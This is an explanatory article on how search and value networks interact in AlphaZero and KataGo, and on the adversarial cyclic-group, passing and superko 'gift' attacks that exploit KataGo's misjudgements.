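# Does deeper search fix a game AI's misjudgements? Value-network errors in agents that know the exact rules

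## How an agent with exact rules and learned judgement chooses a move

AlphaZero and KataGo play board games by combining a search, which tries out sequences of moves under the exact rules, with a neural network, which estimates how good the resulting positions are. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Within 24 hours it was beating a world-champion program in each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows the same design but needs much less computing power to train. Amateurs and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games.

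KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet it has repeatedly lost to an otherwise weak opponent that steers it into positions with a large ring of stones, which its network wrongly rates as safe. KataGo's search applies the rules exactly, so the error must come from the network's evaluation. There are three views on how deeper search affects such an error. It may correct the error, carry it into the chosen move, or, in cases known as lookahead pathology, lead to a worse decision than a shallow search would.

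### The Go that the argument needs

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. A stone stays where it is placed unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty is in atari.

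A group with two eyes, meaning two separate empty spaces that it encloses, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both spaces to capture it, but can't finish filling either one first, because the stone that fills it would have no liberties and capture nothing. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can certainly make them, and dead if it cannot escape capture. In the middle of a game, most groups have not yet made two eyes, so the player has to judge whether they will.

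Some captures in Go could repeat forever. White takes a single black stone, Black immediately takes the capturing stone, and the board returns to its earlier position. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture. The superko rule is broader. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a ban on repeating any earlier board state, though in one version the ban applies only when the same player is to move.

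Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. KataGo trained on variants of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a short rule set for computer play under which the program scores the final board automatically. Losing a large group changes the score greatly under area scoring. If Black loses a group of 40 stones, those 40 points pass to White and the margin moves by about 80, not counting nearby territory.

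A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a large loop and joins up with itself. In this small diagram X is a black stone, O a white stone and a dot an empty point:

```
. . . . . . .
. X X X X X .
. X . O . X .
. X O O O X .
. X . O . X .
. X X X X X .
. . . . . . .
```

The sixteen black stones are the cyclic group, a closed ring in which each stone touches the next. The group has 24 liberties, twenty around the outside and four in the corners of the inner space. If White slowly occupies the twenty outer points, only the four inner ones remain, and Black must save the ring by capturing some of the white stones next to it or by linking it to a safe group elsewhere. If one corner stone is removed, Black still has one connected group, with 23 liberties, but it has two ends and is no longer a closed ring. To a human player, the fight is much the same in both cases. Closed rings of this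 size hardly ever arise in normal games, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023), which first reported the attack on KataGo.

### The network and its training

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output **p** comes from the policy network, or policy head, and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The output v comes from the value network, or value head. In AlphaZero it runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), while KataGo's value head estimates the chance of winning, which in a game without draws carries the same information. The two heads are the last layers of a single network and share everything beneath them.

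Training starts from random weights. The current agent plays both sides of a game, searching before each move, and the program records three things for each position: the position itself, the share of the search's visits that went to each move (written **π**), and, once the game is over, its result z. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

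The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game. The middle term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the visit shares. The last term discourages large weights. KataGo's loss, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), is broadly the same but replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy on win or loss, weighted by 1.5. The agent then plays new games against itself with the updated weights, and this cycle, called self-play, repeats. KataGo's main run in that paper lasted 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

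The policy head learns from a full distribution over moves at every recorded position, whereas the value head gets, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". If Black loses because of one misjudged corner, the label marks all of Black's positions in that game as lost, without showing where the mistake was. Wu added two remedies. KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same computation. It also predicts who will own each intersection at the end, so that an error about one corner produces a correction in that corner. KataGo uses this ownership prediction only in training, not to choose moves.

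The value head estimates how a game would end if two copies of the current agent played it out from the given position, which is narrower than estimating who is winning. If both copies overlook the same weakness in a group, neither attacks or defends it, so the training label doesn't reflect the weakness. Positions that self-play rarely or never produces, called off-distribution positions, contribute almost nothing to the loss.

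In games small enough to solve, researchers can compare v with the result under perfect play. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) used perfect solvers for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex to measure the average distance between the two. Its AlphaZero-style agent learned clearly less accurate values than a simpler method that sets each position's target from the network's own estimates one move later. Some value error is therefore normal after AlphaZero-style training, even in Connect Four. Nobody has a perfect solver for 19×19 Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so researchers have to infer value errors there from lost games and expert analysis.

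### One simulation of the search

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions from the one on the board (the root) and adds one position per simulation. The number of positions it evaluates before a move is called the number of visits. An agent with one visit plays directly from its policy network. For each move a in each position s of the tree, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and a prior P(s,a), which is the probability the policy network gives the move before any search.

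Each simulation begins with selection. From the root, the program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move

argmax over a of  Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits so far to the moves from s, and c is a constant (1.1 in Wu's paper). Q rewards moves that have done well. The other term, the exploration bonus, is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. At the opponent's turns the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it assumes an opponent with the same network.

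Eventually the walk reaches a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, the program works out that position from the rules and adds it to the tree. In the evaluation step, it runs the network once on the new position to get v and the priors for the moves from there. If the game is already over, it uses the true result instead of running the network. In the backup step, it goes back along the path to the root, adds one to each visit count and updates each average with the new value, signed from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was.

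Suppose the root has nine visits. Move A has prior 0.6, six visits and an average of 0.20; move B has prior 0.3, three visits and an average of 0.30; the untried moves share the remaining tenth of the prior and score lower. With c = 1.1, A scores 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.48 and B scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the simulation goes through B. If the new position below B is valued at −0.10, B's average falls from 0.30 to 0.20, its bonus also shrinks, and the next simulation goes through A.

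When the search has used all its visits, the agent either plays the most-visited move or draws a move at random with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and a smaller τ favours the most-visited move more strongly. The Q values affect this choice only by influencing the visit counts.

If all moves from a position have the same Q, the priors alone determine how the search divides its visits. Q and √N(s) don't affect the comparison because they are the same for every move, so each new visit goes to the move with the largest P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)). Visiting a move lowers its ratio, which keeps the ratios close together and 1 + N(s,a) roughly proportional to P(s,a). With priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a hundred visits split 60, 30 and 10. Wu notes the same property and suspects that it matters for stable training, since the visit shares become the policy network's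 next target.

When the Q values differ, the search gives more visits to moves with higher values, but the prior's influence fades slowly. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the visit shares approximate the solution of an optimisation problem that balances high estimated value against closeness to the prior. Under the selection rule, a move that looks worse than the leader by a fixed amount collects visits in proportion to its prior and to the square root of the total number of visits, so a hundredfold increase in search gives it only about ten times as many visits.

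### Where a mistake can still come from

Because the rules are built in, the search computes the result of every move correctly. In Go, it removes the right stones, rejects an illegal recapture and counts the final score accurately, no matter how deep in the tree or how strange the position is.

MuZero, a later DeepMind agent, lacks that guarantee because its search uses a learned model instead of the exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes this model as a function that takes an internal state and a move and returns the next internal state. That state need not correspond to a real board, and errors may compound from one imagined move to the next. MuZero still played Go at least as well as AlphaZero, and its search kept pace with a search on the exact rules even at ten seconds a move, about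 a hundred times the thinking time used in training. In Atari video games, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. When such an agent blunders, its learned model may therefore be the cause, a possibility we can rule out for AlphaZero and KataGo.

Because the agent knows the exact rules, the remaining sources of error are wrong values at the leaves of the tree, priors that lead the search to visit a good move too rarely, and the search itself, which is finite and averages the values it finds.

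Only some value errors seriously harm move choice. Boige and colleagues point out that a value function with the same constant error everywhere would look inaccurate but still rank every move correctly. Errors that vary independently between positions also matter less as the search grows, because Q averages over many leaves and the errors largely cancel. The damaging errors come from blind spots, which are classes of positions that the network consistently misjudges. If every leaf below a move contains the same doomed ring of stones and the value head rates the ring as safe each time, the average is as wrong as the individual estimates. The average changes only once the search reaches the capture, or gets close enough to it for the network to detect it.

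A low prior can keep the search from trying a good move for tens of thousands of visits. In Wu's version of the search, an untried move starts with the value of its parent position minus a penalty, which approaches 0.2 once the explored moves hold nearly all of the prior. Suppose the policy network gives a winning move a probability of one in a thousand, and one favourite has absorbed most of the visits. The winning move gets its first visit only when its bonus of 1.1 × 0.001 × √N(s) slightly exceeds 0.2, which happens at about 35,000 visits. Until then, even a perfect value head would make no difference to how the search rates the winning move, because the search has not evaluated the position after it. The same can happen on the opponent's turns, where the neglected move is the one that refutes the agent's plan.

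In training, KataGo adds random noise to the priors at the root to help the search find good moves with low priors. Wu found informally that noise alone was not enough, because a good move might get a poor evaluation on its first visit and never be visited again. He therefore made the search give a minimum number of visits to any root move it had visited at least once. Match play normally has no such safeguard.

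Averaging can mislead even when the individual estimates are sound. Suppose Black considers a move to which White has one winning reply, and the search tries that reply late. Of 100 visits to White's replies, 95 went to harmless ones worth 0.9 to Black and five to the winning one, worth −1, so the average is still about 0.8. A search that took the best reply at each turn, as classical chess programs do, would have lowered the move's value to −1 as soon as it evaluated the winning reply. MCTS also lowers the value, since its selection rule now sends White's visits to that reply, but it needs about 80 more of them just to bring the average down to zero. If time runs out first, Black's bad move may well still have the most visits.

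The networks supply all of the agent's fallible judgement about positions, but how much their errors affect the move played depends on the search. A serious mistake usually needs both a wrong estimate and a search that fails to overcome it. In the starvation example, halving the penalty on untried moves, with the network unchanged, brings the winning move's first visit forward from about 35,000 visits to about 10,000. The rule for the final choice also matters. When Tseng and colleagues switched one of their KataGo agents to a rule that selects moves by a cautious lower bound on their value, the opponent they were training against it started winning less often, presumably because the agent played better. With unlimited search, every line would end in a finished game, where the rules supply the result and the network's estimate is irrelevant.

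### How strength grows with visits

Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time of their main experiments in 2022. They estimated its strength on the scale of a public ranking of professionals, whose top player was then rated 3,845. Tseng and colleagues did the same for the later networks in their study, when the highest human rating ever recorded was 3,877.

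| Network | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 8 | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 512 | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer network, 2024 | 32,768 | 3,863 | Tseng and colleagues |
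| Transformer network, 2024 | 65,536 | 3,974 | Tseng and colleagues |

Without any search, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues rate it above human level with more than 128 visits, and Tseng and colleagues rate the 2023 and 2024 networks above human level with 64. The threshold for these KataGo networks therefore lies somewhere between 64 and 128 visits. The transformer in the table is a separate agent that Tseng and colleagues trained to test a different network design. It needs about a thousand times as much search to reach the same level.

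These estimates depend on several steps. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, then used games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. An error of a hundred points or more would not be surprising, and it could move the threshold a fair amount in either direction. The larger claim would still hold, because the comparison that Tseng and colleagues report at 4,096 visits implies a rating above 5,100 for the 2022 network, more than a thousand points above any human.

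Over the range that Wang and colleagues measured, KataGo's rating rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the visits, so each doubling of search adds about the same number of points. In chess, the gain shrinks as search increases. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style chess network and measured it against the conventional engine Stockfish. The network scored 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches added about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added about 140.

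Everyone in this debate agrees that more search makes the agent stronger on average in both games. But the ratings come from games between players who are trying to play well, and those games almost never contain a closed ring of forty stones. An agent can therefore gain a thousand rating points from search even if no rated game has tested how well it judges such a ring.

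## The attack on KataGo that exposed the cyclic-group blind spot

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. They call KataGo the victim and its opponent the adversary. The victim's weights never change. The adversary can only place stones and pass, like any player, but it can also run the victim's network on any position and read the output, as can anyone who downloads KataGo.

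A first adversary beat the 2022 KataGo network by luring it into passing too early, so Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The patched version is nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both use 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched version, and this time the adversary learned to capture cyclic groups.

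### How the adversary trains

The procedure, called victim-play, is AlphaZero-style training with games against the victim in place of self-play. Only the adversary's own turns go into the training data, because imitating the victim would not help it. The adversary's network starts from random weights. It has six blocks of layers, compared with the victim's forty, and uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic per position.

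A randomly initialised adversary loses every game to a strong KataGo, so it can learn little from the results alone. It therefore also trains on KataGo's extra targets, such as the ownership prediction, which carry information even in a lost game. It also plays progressively stronger opponents, drawn from the networks that KataGo's developers publish from all stages of its training. The first is an early, small network that plays without search, and the adversary moves on to a stronger one whenever it wins more than half of its games. The eleventh stage is the 2022 network without search. After that, the opponent's network stays the same and its visits roughly double at each stage, up to 131,072 per move. In these later stages, the adversary has to win three games in four before it advances.

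The adversary also searches, usually with 600 visits per move. Ordinary MCTS models the opponent with the searcher's own network. On the opponent's turns, adversarial MCTS instead runs the victim's network on the position and samples a reply from its policy probabilities. It uses the normal selection rule on the adversary's own turns.

This matters because a trap is usually a bad move against a good opponent. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins (+1) unless the victim finds the one reply that refutes it (−1). Once an ordinary search has found the refutation, it sends nearly all its visits there and values the trap close to −1. If the victim's policy network gives the refutation a probability of 5%, the adversary's search follows it in about one simulation in twenty and values the trap at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the adversary sets the trap.

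Wang and colleagues call this variant A-MCTS-S, for "sample", and it models a victim that plays without search. A second variant, A-MCTS-R, for "recursive", runs the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This models the victim far more accurately but multiplies the number of network evaluations by the victim's visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could take about 2.5 million evaluations. The adversary therefore trained with A-MCTS-S. That search underestimates the strength of any victim that searches, though the adversary's network did learn from games against such victims.

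### The course of one game

The *Game analysis* page on the project's website has the record of a typical game, annotated by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers. The victim played Black with 1,600 visits per move. A version of the adversary from late in its training played White with 600.

White's opening moves were poor. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White started to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Players would normally consider such a group dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attack later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

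Black surrounded the "dead" stones with stones that eventually joined into a loop. At move 74 White began using the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, White closed in on the loop in the top left and cut it off from Black's other groups.

At move 189 Black could still have saved the ring and gone on to win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that any human of KataGo's usual strength would easily find the saving move, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. Black played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer be saved. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

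The adversary gives up most of the board to get the ring, so it tends to win or lose by a lot. *Cyclic attack*, another page of the project's website, has sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary wins eight of them, seven by 108 to 134 points, and loses two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary, playing White, lost. In every one it had set up a ring of Black's stones, or a ring with one stone missing. In six, Black broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Black may have recognised the danger, but most of these moves would also have been natural ways to finish off a game it was winning easily. In the other four, White could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but didn't. Some of these failures occurred because the adversary's search assumed that Black would not defend and that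 the capture could therefore wait. The recursive variant of the search found the right move in those cases.

### How the attack developed during training

A Go expert on the team reviewed games from each stage of the adversary's training, which ran for 545 million steps. The early wins followed no pattern he could describe. Around 220 million steps, the adversary was luring the victim into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and by single white stones in atari. The group sometimes formed a ring, but usually did not. The victim would often fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and lose everything on the next move. This attack beat the 2022 network when the network played without search, but won almost no games when it searched with 4,096 visits.

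From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but until nearly 500 million steps it struggled against victims that used search. Wang and colleagues suggest that the captures came too soon after the victim's mistake. They measure this delay as moves-to-capture, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture of its group. Attacks seemed to need a delay of at least three moves to work against a victim using 4,096 visits, and many earlier attacks had shorter delays. Near the end of training, the delays grew longer and the adversary began to win consistently against victims with more search.

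### Results against the 2022 network

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

Given the sample sizes, chance could shift the figures in the last two rows by only about one percentage point either way. The original victim did no better than the patched one, so the attack does not depend on side effects of the passing rule. At a million visits and above, the adversary still won most of its games, though a smaller share than at lower visit counts.

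Anyone could in principle beat KataGo by training a better Go player for longer, so it matters how much computation the attack took. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, at most 14% of the victim's total, which was at least 15,881 days. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the victim's 57 million. Its share of the computation is larger than its share of the games because the victim searched deeply in the late games, so each one took more computation. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of the victim's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

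Two further tests suggest that the adversary wins by building rings rather than by calculating deeply. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search didn't help and may have hurt. Against a victim with 8,192 visits, the adversary won games only on boards of 12×12 and larger, the same boards on which it builds rings.

### Why the wins do not show general strength

Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of its games is about 620 points stronger than its opponent. KataGo's 2022 network rates above 5,100 with 4,096 visits, so the adversary's win rate against it would imply a rating above 5,700, about 1,800 points higher than any human has ever reached.

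In fact it loses to beginners. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played it twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games* on the same website. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on the online server KGS. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level. (Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards.)

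If the adversary were strong in general, it would have beaten the amateurs too. The results instead form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating can describe such a cycle, so the adversary must be relying on a weakness particular to KataGo that ordinary opponents neither share nor exploit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that games like Go have fewer such cycles as players get stronger, which had given some reason not to expect one here.

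The adversary had one disadvantage in these human games, because its search modelled each person as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have made much difference, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. During training, its win rate against the earliest and weakest network in the curriculum fell while its results against the stronger ones improved. The weakest network seems to judge the threatened groups no better than the stronger ones do, but it makes many defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group.

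Strange play alone doesn't explain the wins either. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs that play random moves, follow the edge of the board or mirror the opponent. The best one won 45% of its games against the original 2022 network when the network played Black without search. None worked well when the network searched with as few as four visits.

### What the victim forecasts as it loses

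In the games it loses, the victim typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error of these forecasts at 4,096 visits, using KataGo's cross-entropy training loss. On this measure, a 99% forecast of a win has an error of ln 100, or about 4.6, if the player loses, while an even forecast has an error of 0.69 whatever the result. In the games the adversary won, the victim's average error stayed well above its self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

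Part of that score penalizes the value network for reasonable forecasts. Before move 189 in the annotated game, Black was winning with good play, so a forecast above 90% was reasonable for the position even though it got the result wrong. The clear errors come after the ring can no longer be saved. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's home page, describes the victim as still confident many moves after it can no longer win. Pelrine later saw the same thing in his own game against a KataGo bot. The bot's ring was lost 48 moves before he captured it, and the bot resigned only after the capture.

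The collapse is not always a single drop. In one randomly chosen game, the victim played White with 4,096 visits and gave these forecasts:

| Move | Victim's forecast of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273. A ko fight was under way during these moves, and one mistake can decide a ko fight, so some of the swings may reflect real changes in who was winning. But the adversary's own forecasts generally changed much more slowly and were less extreme. A search of 4,096 visits therefore sometimes detected the danger, but could miss it again a few moves later.

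### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues then ran the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two open-source programs trained by self-play that it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The samples are small, so the true win rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1.5% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are still remarkable for a player of novice strength, since the best humans almost never beat either program.

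The adversary's low win rate against these programs doesn't show that they judge rings well, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies and so kept mispredicting theirs. Pelrine, who could adapt, did much better, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beating it at 100,000. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and *Vision transformer*, also on the project's website, lists Golaxy as vulnerable too.

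The Financial Times placed Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. He learned the method by studying the adversary's games and had no computer help while playing. He first builds an inner group and lets the program surround it, or lures it into doing so. Then he surrounds that ring and makes sure of the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move, and its losing mistake came later. He had the ring surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

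Pelrine's longest series was on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot then available on the server. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker side places before the game. With nine, a professional would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. The nine stones also made the attack harder to begin, because the bot's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's group, but the encirclement had many holes. The bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither and resigned after losing the group at move 227.

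A match from July 2026 helps show how large a nine-stone handicap is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two handicap stones from KataGo and lost the first game, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* by the Korean journalist 강 (2026). Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win the match narrowly, while an amateur using the cyclic attack could give the AI nine stones and still win. The comparison is loose because the programs and conditions differed.

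All the attack results above concern programs from 2023 or earlier. KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Board* that defences of this kind stop the original adversary, but that newly trained adversaries can still win. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb", even when giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. He said the method came from pitting a very weak AI against a strong one, which closely matches the history of the cyclic attack. But the Chinese news report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no program version, search setting or game record, so his claim is weak evidence about the networks of 2026.

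## The view that deeper search repairs value errors

The argument for deeper search is that an agent that knows the exact rules gets the true result whenever its search follows a line of play to the end of the game, however badly its value head misjudged the positions on the way. Wang and colleagues accept that an agent with infinite search would evaluate every move perfectly. No computer can run that search, so the dispute is about how much of the benefit a practical amount of search provides, though for some blind spots it provides nearly all of it.

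### Why unlimited search would remove every value error

Superko rules out endless repetition, so every line of play in Go eventually ends. Each time the search reaches a finished game, it records the true result. The argument works backwards from these finished games.

Suppose every legal move in a position leads to one that the search already values correctly. The exploration bonus of a neglected move contains √N(s), which grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed deficit in Q and the move gets another visit. Every legal move therefore keeps getting visits, as long as the policy network gives it a nonzero probability. But the visits to a clearly worse move grow only with the square root of the total, so its share shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the average contains only the best move's value, which is the correct value of the position. The same reasoning then applies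 one move earlier, and so on back to the root. The network's guesses stay in the averages, but each one counts only once, while the finished games count more and more often.

No real search of a 19×19 board comes near this limit. But to correct a mistake about a doomed ring, the search only has to reach the capture, not the end of the game. The ring is then off the board, and the value head evaluates a more ordinary position in which one side is far behind.

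Not every line of the search has to reach the capture. Suppose the value head rates positions with the doomed ring at 0.98 for Black and positions after the capture at −0.95, and Black also has a saving move worth 0.90. Once about 4% of the estimates beneath the losing move come from after the capture, its average drops below 0.90 and the saving move has the higher value.

### The passing attack

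Search repairs an error fastest when the game is about to end. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, which got KataGo to pass too early, depended on such an error.

This adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves most of the rest to KataGo, but it also scatters stones across KataGo's area. Human players would remove these stones as dead, but the automatic scoring in these matches removes them only where KataGo's surrounding groups would be safe even if KataGo never moved again. Elsewhere the stones stay on the board, and an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither side. KataGo could easily play on and capture the stones. If it passes instead, the adversary also passes and wins with the points from its corner. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional settings for human-style scoring, so KataGo lost under rules it had trained on.

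In 250 games against the adversary, playing without search, the 2022 network passed and lost 247 times and won three. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's own network, which had trained on games like these, put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%. A neural network can therefore judge such positions accurately, even if it is much smaller than KataGo's.

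Search has to look only two moves ahead to find the true result. After trying KataGo's pass, the search can try the adversary's pass in reply, and the rules then score the game as a loss for KataGo. The network's estimate after KataGo's pass is about 0.99 on the scale from −1 to +1. One visit to the finished game lowers the average value of KataGo's pass to about zero, and a second lowers it to about −0.34. The selection rule keeps sending the opponent's visits to the winning reply, so the average keeps falling.

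The adversary won all 160 games against the network without search, but only 15.3% when the network used 8 visits. Much of that drop came from the adversary's faulty model of KataGo as playing without search. With a recursive variant of its search, which modelled KataGo's search accurately, the adversary won 87.8% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits or more, the exploit no longer worked, even when the adversary searched more.

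An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, was even more fragile. Without search, it lost every game to both a program that plays random legal moves and one that plays random moves around the edge. With four visits, it became much harder to beat.

The passing adversary had trained only against victims that didn't search. If it had trained against victims using 32 visits, it might have found a version of the attack that still worked against them. The cyclic adversary did train against victims that searched, so the passing attack is better evidence about errors exposed when the game ends within two moves than about blind spots in general.

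### The gift attack

The second short blind spot concerns superko. Tseng and colleagues found it when they attacked KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had by then been trained on ring positions for a year. The trap centres on three neighbouring points on one line, shown here without the surrounding stones. The victim is White (O) and the adversary is Black (X).

```
. O .    White has one stone here
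O O .    White adds a second
. . X    Black captures both
. O .    White's recapture would restore the first row
```

Under positional superko, the version that ignores whose turn it is, White therefore cannot recapture at once. The other version would allow it, because the position would repeat with Black to move instead of White. Black uses the next move to make the captured space into an eye. If the surrounding black group already has another eye, this makes the previously dead group permanently safe. White can prevent this by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, since the exchange changes the board and makes the recapture legal, so the attacker keeps such threats to a minimum. White gains nothing from adding the second stone even where superko plays no part, which makes the gift hard to explain as a calculated risk.

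*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one such game at 512 visits. By move 24, the victim estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless, and repeated the offer several times in two parts of the board. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top, which meant that another offer there would revive its whole group. The victim made that offer at move 344 and was still ahead, but it did the same on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

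Wu describes the weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep that the policy and value heads share. The network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, yet its predictions for the gift positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in almost all positions. The shape also turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the extra stone is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and did not learn the rare exception.

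Exact rules help directly here. After the search has added the second white stone and removed both, White's recapture is not among the legal moves. Within another move or two Black has its second eye, and the value head has a much more familiar position to evaluate.

The adversary won 91% of games against a search of 512 visits, even though a search of that size can easily look four moves ahead. The shared blind spot is probably part of the reason, because a policy head that misses the danger in the gift will tend to direct few visits to its refutation. *Positional adversarial training* also suggests that the attacker has to balance the rest of the board, so that White neither finds a much more valuable move elsewhere nor searches the local area closely. A game can also give the adversary many chances. If the search avoided nine dangerous gifts out of ten, an adversary with ten independent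 chances would still receive at least one in about 65% of games. The win rate per game therefore overstates how often the search misjudges a single position.

The gift attack wins less often as the victim searches more. To judge how quickly an attack's win rate should fall, Tseng and colleagues have the victim play a copy of itself whose search stays fixed, and measure how quickly extra visits help the victim. By that baseline, the December 2023 network overcomes the gift attack fairly efficiently. The win rate of one ring attack on another defended network also fell sharply, from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The win rates of the strongest ring attacks fell more slowly than the baseline.

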